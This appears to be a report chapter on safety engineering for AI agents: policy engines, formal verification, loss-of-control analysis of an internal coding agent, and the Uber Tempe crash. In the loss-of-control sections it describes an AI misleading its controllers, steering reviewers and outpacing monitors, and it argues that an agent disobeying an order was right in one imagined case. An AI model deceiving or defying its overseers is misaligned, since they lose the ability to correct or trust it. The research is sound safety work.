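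Software can enforce an order of calls with an automaton, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states and changes state when something happens. The policy engine in *Sapien* (2026) compiles its rules into one. For the calendar, one state could mean that the agent has no email it must send, and another that it must email Bob. Updating the meeting puts the automaton in the second state, where the engine refuses every call except the email to Bob.

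The table traces a permitted and a blocked sequence of calls by the calendar agent. The two sequences share the first two calls and differ in the email. The example assumes that the engine can identify which data each call uses and has recorded the user's agreement to share the new time.

| Call | Data it uses | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | None | Not applicable | Allowed. The events come back with their labels |
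| `update_event`, moving the meeting to three | Meeting, new time | User, Bob | Allowed. The agent now owes Bob an email |
| Permitted ending: `send_email` to Bob with the new time | Meeting title, new time | User, Bob | Allowed. The agent owes nothing |
| Blocked ending: `send_email` to Bob with the new time and the reason | Meeting title, new time, appointment title | User | Blocked, because Bob may not read the appointment title |

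When the email is blocked, the meeting has already been moved and Bob doesn't know. The agent can try sending the email again without the reason, and is more likely to do so if it learns why the email was blocked. Sapien's engine returns a message that identifies the argument that failed and the test it failed.

But an engine that can only refuse calls cannot fully enforce the notification rule. If the agent stops working after `update_event`, there is no call to refuse, and Bob hears nothing. The engine could send a standard notice itself, or it could hold back the update until the agent has written an acceptable email, then carry out both. Holding back the update would also deal with an email that the privacy rule blocks, since the meeting would stay at noon until the agent had written one it was allowed to send.

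### Four kinds of rule and the labels they need

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids a flow of data or a sequence of calls | Private data must not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires one | Every attendee must get an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits one without asking the user | The first email to each attendee after an update goes out automatically |
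| Confirmation | Makes the user decide | The user must confirm before private information goes into an email |

The allowlist exists because people who receive too many confirmation requests stop reading them. Somebody who has clicked "yes" for twenty harmless emails will probably click it for the one that mentions the clinic. The agent is therefore meant to ask only when the answer could lead to a loss.

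Developers can make the rules more or less strict. A conservative policy might forbid `send_email` after `list_events` to keep event details private. This would also stop the agent from telling Bob about most changes, because it must list events to find a clash. A looser policy might allow emails that follow an approved template, or require confirmation only for recipients outside the company.

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes how such a check can run. A program intercepts the tool call and compares it with the policy and the history of earlier calls. It then lets the call through, refuses it, asks for approval or alters it, for example by removing part of an argument. Afterwards it redacts the tool's output where necessary and records what happened. None of these outcomes can trigger a call that the agent failed to make, so enforcing a mustlist needs an additional mechanism.

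The rules also depend on labels, which agents currently have no reliable way to get. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools, but its descriptions of how a tool behaves are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require labels on every tool for its capabilities (whether it can read, write or execute), the confidentiality of its data, and how far its output can be trusted. Labels can also record uncertainty, so if a tool marks a title as "unsure" under personal information, the engine can ask the user.

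A "private" tag is too coarse for the calendar, because the title of the work meeting is private to most people but not to Bob. The proposed format lets developers add their own tags, so a custom tag could list the permitted readers.

Labels can also be wrong. If the clinic's booking system adds the whole office as attendees, or the calendar tool marks every title as public, the engine will pass the medical appointment to Bob without detecting the error. The researchers think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For outside tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

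### Why the check sits outside the model

Putting both rules in the agent's instructions would be much easier, but agents often break rules given this way. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the calendar paper (Hong, Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner), tested an airline service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant, all with their rules in the instructions. Depending on the agent and the conditions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that ordinary software could have enforced. The worst result came from the medical assistant when simulated users tried to make it misbehave.

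Better models break fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, and newer models may do better still. But a company that holds medical records needs a guarantee that certain actions cannot happen, which a lower violation rate doesn't provide.

Doshi and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check every tool call before it runs. The check still works if the agent misunderstands the rule or follows malicious instructions hidden in an email. APPA takes the same approach and treats the model as entirely untrusted. It relies instead on other components, including the checking program and the declared descriptions of the tools. These are smaller and more predictable than a language model, so engineers can examine them properly.

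The check covers only calls that pass through it. If a product team later gives the calendar agent a tool for running code, the agent might be able to send email without calling `send_email`. Either the engine must control what the code can reach, or the agent should not have the tool.

### What the Alloy check established

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible case up to a fixed size for one that breaks a stated condition. The model contained the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The researchers defined a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it. They represented safeguards, such as the user's confirmation, as steps that must occur at particular points.

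Without the policies, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email, but with them it found none. It also confirmed that the policies still allowed useful sequences, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. This matters because a policy that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

Within the limits of the model, the check is good evidence that the rules are consistent and do what the researchers intended. There could still be a leak that needs a longer sequence of calls than the analyser tried. The model also assumes that the labels are correct and that the engine intercepts every call, which are the assumptions most likely to fail in running software. The check did not involve a language model, and the researchers had not yet built the policy engine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues more generally that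 a formal guarantee is only as good as the formal model behind it.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, brought verification closer to working software. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. They represented the AI as a procedure that could return any action the framework accepts, and proved that the framework would obey its policy whatever the AI returned. The policy let the agent read files only in one folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The proof covers action sequences of any length, and they compiled the verified program into working Python.

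Their guarantee also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified framework, and that the policy expresses what its designers want. Moon and Varshney found a failure of the second assumption in their own work, where language models wrote the formal specifications. In some runs the models left a field empty, so a rule about its contents was true only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three of their automatic quality tests. The equivalent for the calendar agent would be a proof that no recorded email contains private data when the system records no emails.

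### Enforcement in running agents

The calendar paper ends with a plan to build the policy engine. The nearest follow-up is the guardrail study by Hong and colleagues, who added checks to the three agents they tested but did not build the calendar agent. They first examined 126 requirements and judged that software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it, were enough for 88 of those. The other five needed information flow control or temporal logic.

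The calendar agent needs both, so it may be harder to secure than many commercial agents. It is also possible that the benchmarks contain few cases of one person's information reaching another. The benchmarks' developers wrote the policies for two of the three agents. The researchers generated the medical assistant's policy, partly with an automated STPA tool that produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled 4% of these and condensed the sample further. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how many requirements software can enforce, but a hospital could not choose its safeguards this way.

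The other 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", which a computer can check. But a passenger who wrote "I want my money back" would then get no compensation.

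With the checks in place, no run could break an enforceable rule, because the software rejected every call that would have done so. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, which is a more informative result. Success rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical assistant. The gains on the airline tasks were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think the refusal messages helped, because an agent that learns why a call failed can try something else.

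Dantas and colleagues report a much worse result from a study on a related benchmark. A safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Part of the difference may be that the checks in the guardrail study covered every rule the researchers counted, which left no such route. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating. How much usefulness an agent loses to this kind of enforcement probably depends heavily on the agent and on how completely the rules cover its tools.

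### Proposals for AI with formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would extend this kind of assurance far beyond calendars. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

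The calendar specifications need only a very simple world model because they concern only what an email contains and when the agent sends it. A rule that Bob must never find out about the illness would also require the verifier to have a model of what Bob already knows and what he might infer from a sudden change to a meeting time.

An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

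(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the calendar's labels are the only source of error, and the chance of a wrong label is at most one in a thousand at each step. Over a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of no leak falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The true probability could be much higher, because most wrong labels would do no harm, but the proof alone wouldn't show that.

The paper also ranks ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. An instruction such as "do not reveal private information", which the AI interprets for itself, is at level 2. The calendar rules fit level 3, which covers handwritten specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 5, AI writes a specification in parts and people audit every part. Level 7 would capture everything people might want in every situation, and nobody knows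 how to write that. Like Doshi and colleagues, who confine themselves to agents with one task, Dalrymple and colleagues expect specification to be much easier for narrow systems than for general ones.

They add that the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. STPA is far less ambitious, but it gives a level 3 specification a traceable origin. For example, the rule that the calendar agent must email Bob can be traced back to the attendees and their interest in hearing about changes.

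Later work has mostly aimed at the software around AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, but it included proofs about AI-written code and containment measures among the promising directions. Later that year, Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon. The programme put more effort into general verification tools instead, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

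*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also predicts that AI coding agents will make formal verification less work, though it says verification cannot remove every risk. If proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty will lie in deciding what to prove. The revised plan for ARIA's programme includes research into how people and AI can write and review formal specifications together.

Sapien's engine generates a policy from the user's request, so a developer doesn't have to write one for every task. But a user who types "sort out my clashes for tomorrow" mentions neither privacy nor Bob's need to know. The policy will include rules about these only if the engine adds them, and a proof that the agent obeyed the policy would not reveal that they were missing.

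## A coding agent inside an AI company

The calendar agent served one person and had three tools, so a single program could check everything it did. AI companies also give their own engineers agents that write code and run commands, sometimes for a whole day at a time. Some of the code these agents change may belong to the systems that train, test or monitor AI models. Controlling such an agent takes code reviewers, a monitoring team, security staff and executives as well as software, so some of the constraints have to cover how these people work.

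Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś studied this arrangement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a workshop paper from June 2026. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company that needs until Friday to reverse a change that will do serious harm on Wednesday has lost control of that change, even if its staff know how to reverse it.

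The researchers applied three methods to the same company. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for missing responsibilities and feedback, STPA to look for unsafe commands, and FRAM to look for ways that ordinary work could weaken the safeguards.

### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues invented the company, basing it on safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on research on controlling AI agents, and on laws in California and the European Union. They made assumptions where these sources left gaps. A fault in the invented company is therefore a reason to check real companies for it, but does not show that any of them has it.

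They gave the company a reasonable set of safeguards:

- Security controls limit who and what can reach the models and other sensitive resources.
- People normally review the agent's code before it joins the shared code, and approve any command that is not on an approved list.
- At least some agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.
- An AI monitor examines the agents' sessions and another program filters its warnings. A small team then looks at a few dozen cases a week.
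- Employees can report worrying behaviour, and a safety team investigates.

The researchers examined what could still go wrong with all of this in place. They listed six losses from the developer's point of view, including lost revenue and reputation. The one most specific to a coding agent is the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They treated harm to the rest of society as a higher-level loss, outside the system they studied. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a company that adopted the same list might give too little weight to an accident that harms the public far more than it harms the company.

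### Searching a description for missing owners

Cody Fleming developed STECA in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, because STPA works better once a design has some detail. At the start of a project, engineers usually have only a concept of operations, which describes in ordinary language what the system is for, who will run it and how. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains how to analyse such a document.

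The analyst goes through the text and asks what part each person or machine plays in controlling something. It may be a controller, a sensor that supplies feedback, an actuator that carries out commands, or the process under control. The analyst assembles the answers into a control structure and checks it for three kinds of problem:

- Nobody is responsible for one of the safety constraints, or somebody who is responsible also has a goal that conflicts with it.
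- A controller has no suitable goal, no means of acting, or no feedback.
- Several controllers can act on the same process without coordinating.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on a plan for American air traffic in which every aircraft would follow a path fixed in space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and keeping each one on its path. These goals conflict if the path leads towards another aircraft. The resulting constraint is that separation takes precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. An earlier analysis of the plan, using a traditional method, had listed "human error" as a cause of one hazard, which is almost no help to a designer deciding what to change.

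AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their imaginary company. In the first pass, they used only real companies' documents and laws in force. They marked each part of the control structure as stated, implied or absent, and left the absent parts empty. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged whether each requirement was supported, contradicted or unknown. The paper gives no totals for these verdicts, so its main results come from the first pass.

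That pass covered 15 controllers and 21 control relationships and produced about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items. The public documents describe monitoring and enforcement in fairly good detail, but they give much less detail on who sets the rules and who coordinates the people enforcing them.

**Actions with no named owner.** The documents describe four actions without naming who carries them out: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risks from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust, and reporting incidents to the regulator. Californian law requires the incident reports and regular summaries of the risk assessments, so an outsider could reasonably expect to find out who produces them.

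Four mechanisms enforce rules on the agent: access controls, the list of approved commands, automated tests of the code's security, and the sandbox. The documents do not identify who writes the rules for any of them. Suppose engineers obtain fifty small exceptions to the sandbox over a year, each for a good reason. A code reviewer who looks at one change at a time will not notice their combined effect, but someone responsible for the whole policy might.

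A senior safety executive can allow temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but the researchers found no named person with the power to withdraw a model. They overstate this slightly, because their own table lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making larger decisions about scaling. The documents still don't name anyone who can pause a model already in use when something looks wrong, which an engineer on a night shift would need to know.

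The same table lists no source of feedback for either of the executive's decisions, another gap that the paper does not discuss. The public documents therefore do not explain how the executive would learn that an early release had gone badly.

A real company may have any of these owners without having published their names. A designer can turn the findings into constraints without knowing whether it does. Every policy that software enforces must have a named owner who sees all the exceptions in force. Someone with the authority and the means to pause a model must be on duty whenever agents are running. Whoever allows early use of a model must receive that model's monitoring results.

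### Safeguards that lag behind the model

For the STPA, the researchers drew a much simpler control structure with three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent. The company's code is at the bottom. The team and the engineer can each shut down an instance (one running copy) of the agent.

One of the eight hazards, labelled H-4, is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or the autonomy it has been given. Inverting this hazard produces the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. Another constraint requires the system to detect any mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

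"At all times" is a demanding standard because a company can only compare its safeguards with the abilities it knows about. The constraint on detecting a mismatch is easier to turn into something an engineer can check. For example, the company could record the conditions under which it has tested each safeguard. If it has tested the monitor on sessions of up to an hour and an engineer starts one that will last all day, software can detect the difference and prompt the engineer to shorten the task or arrange closer supervision.

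The researchers then went through seven commands in the control structure and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. In one, the safety team's command successfully shuts down an instance, but only after the instance has produced harmful output.

Their tables link the late shutdown to H-4 and two other hazards, but not to H-6, in which the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. H-6 seems the closer match, since a shutdown can come too late even when the safeguards suit the model. An engineer who used the tables to find every unsafe command behind H-6 would therefore miss the late shutdown.

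### How quickly people have to respond

For H-6, the researchers require that the time needed for detection and intervention be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". An engineer cannot test this as written, because it compares a time with a speed. A simple inequality between times, offered here as an illustration and not taken from the paper, makes the requirement checkable:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

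Detection time runs from the harmful action until a person who can respond knows about it. Decision time is how long that person or team takes to choose a response. Action time is how long they take to carry it out, including reversing any changes. Time to harm runs from the same harmful action until the damage occurs.

Suppose an agent starts a four-hour session at nine in the morning. At ten it submits a faulty change to the program that backs up the company's data, and the change will go live at two in the afternoon. The public documents describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, with a person seeing the case roughly half an hour later. The session ends at one, so somebody sees the warning at half past one. The team takes 20 minutes to decide and 15 minutes to withdraw the change, and finishes at five past two:

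210 + 20 + 15 = 245 minutes, which is more than 240

Faster decisions would be a poor basis for a safety constraint. If the team halved its decision time, it would finish at five to two and prevent this damage, but the next faulty change might go live at noon. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the session to end. The company could monitor long sessions while they are still running, or it could hold changes to important programs until the monitor has reported and somebody has dealt with any warning. With such a hold, a flagged change cannot do damage before people respond.

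Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose that if the agent is too fast for the people overseeing it, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. Holding back everything would make the agent much less useful, so a company would probably apply the delay only to changes that are hard to undo.

An engineer checking the inequality should use the longest plausible times on the left and the shortest plausible time on the right. A team that responds in ten minutes on average may still take six hours on a Sunday night. The paper lists four causes of the late shutdown, and each lengthens a particular part of the response. The constraints in the table are illustrative.

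| Cause | Time it lengthens | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A warning exists but reaches the team late or not at all | Detection | If an agent's activity records stop reaching the monitor, the agent must pause |
| Routine alerts bury the warning | Detection | Alerts about changes that are hard to undo must go into a separate queue |
| The team sees the need to act, but its procedure is slow | Decision | The person on duty must be able to stop an agent without further approval |
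| Other software has already used the harmful output | Action | The team must be able to find and reverse every change from a session |

The last cause shows why action time has to include repairs. Stopping the agent takes seconds but doesn't fix code that other programs are already running.

### How ordinary work can weaken good controls

An analyst using FRAM assumes the controls work as designed and asks whether normal variation in people's work could still lead to harm. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. People never have quite enough time or information, so they adjust how they work, and the adjustments nearly always turn out fine. The variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, but variations in several activities can coincide and amplify one another. He calls this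 functional resonance, by analogy with the way small, regular pushes can shake a structure to pieces.

The analyst first lists the functions, the activities needed to get the work done, and describes each by up to six aspects. The table's definitions follow Hollnagel (2017), and its examples come from the coding study.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: integrating a change into the company's code |
|---|---|---|
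| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A change submitted for review |
| Output | The result | New code in use |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | The automated test system is working |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What supervises or regulates it | Review requirements and the monitor's risk score |
| Time | Time limits that affect how people do it | The date of the next release |

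The aspects connect the functions. According to *How to Build a FRAM Model*, each output must appear as another function's input, precondition, resource, control or time, and each of those must come from another function's output. This rule helps expose missing activities. Hollnagel teaches the method with the instructions on a cup of instant noodles, which include pouring in boiling water but omit boiling it. The boiling water must be some function's output, so the analyst has to add a function for boiling it.

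After describing the functions, the analyst considers how each one's output can vary, looks for variations that could reinforce one another, and recommends ways to monitor or dampen them. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions and studied variation in four of them: developing software with the agent, generating the code, integrating changes, and monitoring the agent. The other two, providing the infrastructure and setting the policies, mostly form the background.

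They found four patterns, none of which requires anything to break or anybody to behave badly.

**Drift in the controls.** Over several months, engineers accumulate exceptions to the permission rules. The monitoring team deletes alert rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so each change gets less attention. These are all sensible responses to pressure to work quickly and avoid false alarms, but they loosen the controls at the same time.

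Loosening several controls together is especially damaging because the effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one in ten. The chance that it gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each check drifts until it misses three in ten, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 27 in a thousand. Tripling each check's miss rate therefore makes the harmful change 27 times as likely to get through. If the checks also tend to miss the same changes, the chance can be as high as 300 in a thousand.

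A manager who looks only at the monitoring team's decision to delete an alert rule will probably find it reasonable. Somebody has to measure all the controls together to catch the drift. The company could give every exception an expiry date, limit the number of changes per reviewer, and regularly submit harmless test faults to see how many get through.

The researchers' model fits this pattern less well than their description does. They left out reviewers' time because they considered it always available, but the drift depends partly on that time being scarce. Anyone who repeats the analysis should include it.

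**A sudden model upgrade.** The company replaces the model behind the agent with a more capable one. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but engineers, reviewers and monitoring staff work exactly as they did the day before, and the monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. Suppose the monitoring team set its alerts for an agent that usually changed three or four files per session, and the new one routinely changes sixty. The alerts may now go off constantly, or the new agent may make kinds of mistakes that the old alert rules do not cover.

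Drift and an upgrade can both produce H-4, the mismatch between safeguards and capability, but they call for different constraints. Drift has no starting date, so the company has to keep measuring. An upgrade happens on a particular day, so the company can set conditions that must be met first. For instance, no engineer may use a new model until the monitoring team has tested its alerts on that model and the company has checked that reviewers can keep up with the code it produces. If somebody makes the model available before then, it should have the narrow permissions of an untested system.

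The agent reads the existing code before writing more, and over time it will have written much of that code, including tests and documentation. If it habitually overlooks one kind of mistake, its tests will probably miss that mistake too, and people who rely on those tests will be judging the agent by its own standards. The company could require the most important tests to have an author independent of the agent.

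**Explanations can steer the reviewer.** The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it, which is easier than deciding whether the code is right. The researchers think this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this fairly easily by having half its reviewers write down an initial assessment before they see the explanation.

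### Why FRAM needs to see the work being done

Hollnagel distinguishes work as people imagine it, which appears in manuals and plans, from work as people actually do it. FRAM can describe either, but its main purpose is to describe work as people actually do it, because the variations that matter seldom appear in procedures. For example, people approve changes more quickly on a Friday afternoon, but this isn't written in any company's review policy.

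Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only documents and so analysed imagined work. Their four patterns are plausible predictions about what to look for, but do not show whether drift is happening in any company or how far it has gone. To find out, someone would need figures such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. The researchers want developers to publish summaries of such figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of it could help an attacker.

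A designer with no existing work to observe can at least simulate it. HSSIB's *The investigators toolkit FRAM*, a guide from England's health safety investigators, describes using FRAM before a new procedure is tested, and updating the model as people carry out the procedure in a simulation. An AI company could do the same with a few engineers, a reviewer and a test copy of its code, well before giving everyone the agent.

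FRAM also assumes that whoever does the work intends an acceptable result, which may not be true of an AI agent. It examines how well-intentioned actions can combine to cause harm, so it is poorly suited to analysing a system that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers kept to patterns that could occur without deliberate subversion. They dropped two other ideas, one because the company's existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

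Another mismatch is that FRAM normally treats machines as steady and people as variable. A coding agent varies as much as a person does, but works at a machine's speed and without a colleague's sense of the situation. The researchers had to override this assumption, and they suggest that the method needs a new category for such systems.

### Loss of control in a single loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, an earlier study by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), does cover an agent that resists or deceives its controllers. It starts from STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, so a system that has left its safe limits is by definition one that somebody has lost control of. The study aims to list the ways this can happen when the system contains an AI.

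They studied the simplest arrangement they could, in which people control a process that includes an AI by sending it commands and receiving feedback. They examined each part of this loop in turn and listed the causes of failure in a table. Analysts can use the table as a source of prompts when looking for loss scenarios, the last step of STPA.

Several entries match what Carlucci and colleagues found in their imaginary company. People may underestimate the AI's capabilities and rely on safeguards meant for a weaker system, which is the mismatch in H-4. They may think and act too slowly to correct a much faster machine. Barrett and colleagues add that people in this position have to predict what the AI will do, and will probably do so badly. Controls may also deteriorate over years without incident, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. The agreement between the studies is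 weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Fillingham worked on both and both rely on the same accident model.

The 2025 study covers two kinds of cause that the coding study treats more briefly. One is reluctance to switch off an AI, even when people know they should, because the business depends on it or they have staked their reputations on it. They may also relax a rule after a year that was quiet only by luck. Better monitoring would not fix this. A company could decide in advance which findings require a shutdown, and give the shutdown decision to somebody whose bonus does not depend on the product.

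The other kind of cause is an AI with goals of its own, which may ignore commands or mislead its controllers. This changes how a designer should read the inequality above, because if the feedback is false, the problem may never be detected, and a quick decision and fast shutdown will not help. The coding study lists misleading feedback among its STPA loss scenarios, but FRAM cannot develop the idea much further. As with MILTON's figures on road deaths, at least some of the evidence about the AI must come from a source it cannot influence.

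Barrett and colleagues tried out their table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. In one scenario, suspects start using new code words, and the agency misses a threat because it takes too long to approve and install an update. In another, the controllers order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain word. The agent works out that this would swamp the staff with false alarms, and does not comply. When the controllers notice and force it to obey, they make it more likely that a real threat will go unread. Here the disobedient agent was right, and a constraint that it must always follow orders would have made the system less safe. A better constraint would let the agent object and require the controllers to read the objection before they insist.

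The study is narrower than the coding study in other ways. It covers only a system in operation, with human controllers and no layers of management above them, and it leaves out interactions among several AIs. Five of the 15 controllers at the company in the coding study are AIs, including the monitor and an automated code reviewer, so an analyst would have to apply the table to one loop at a time and would still miss problems between loops. Barrett and colleagues describe the table as preliminary. They found it straightforward to use on the intelligence agency, but they had written both the table and the example, and they did not compare the table with any other method.

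They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than its controllers, for which an effective control structure might not exist. They think the analysis could still be useful in that case, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.

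## Two failures in which a constraint was missing

Most of the systems analysed so far had harmed nobody when analysts studied them, so it is hard to tell whether the resulting constraints would have prevented harm. After a failure, investigators can see which constraints would have prevented it. Two failures have detailed public accounts. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2026, AI models gained access to real organisations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet.

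The constraints proposed below for both cases are reconstructions made in hindsight. Some were missing from the design altogether, while others existed as rules that nobody checked. For the unchecked rules, a better analysis would have helped little without better supervision.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while travelling at 39 mph. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The operator, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

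The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
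| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and driving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around it |
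| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The software detected an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | A warning sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following a lane. Each time an object's classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay still. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects and did not treat any of them as crossing.

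The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could still use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross there, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. Adding the missing goal alone would therefore not have saved this woman. After the crash, Uber added the goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

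### The second before braking

Uber's software delayed braking for one second in an emergency, which roughly meant a situation where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the pause, the car braked as hard as it was allowed to. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

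The recorded speeds give a rough idea of what the pause cost. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Tempe police found that this car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. When the pause began, it was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Its shortest stopping distance was

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

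so a perfect emergency stop would have just avoided her. At the software's own limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 metres. When the pause ended, 3.5 metres were left, and even full braking would only have reduced the impact speed to about 36 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so braking without the pause might still have led to a collision, but a much slower one.

Uber included the pause because its engineers expected false alarms and did not want the car to brake violently for no reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. Those crashes may have had other causes, but they make the concern understandable.

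### A car with fewer safeguards than the original

The Volvo had a factory-installed system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so engineers could have solved the problem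 without disabling the factory system.

Uber had also removed the second employee who, until autumn 2017, rode in each car and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording simpler, and Uber gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

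Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

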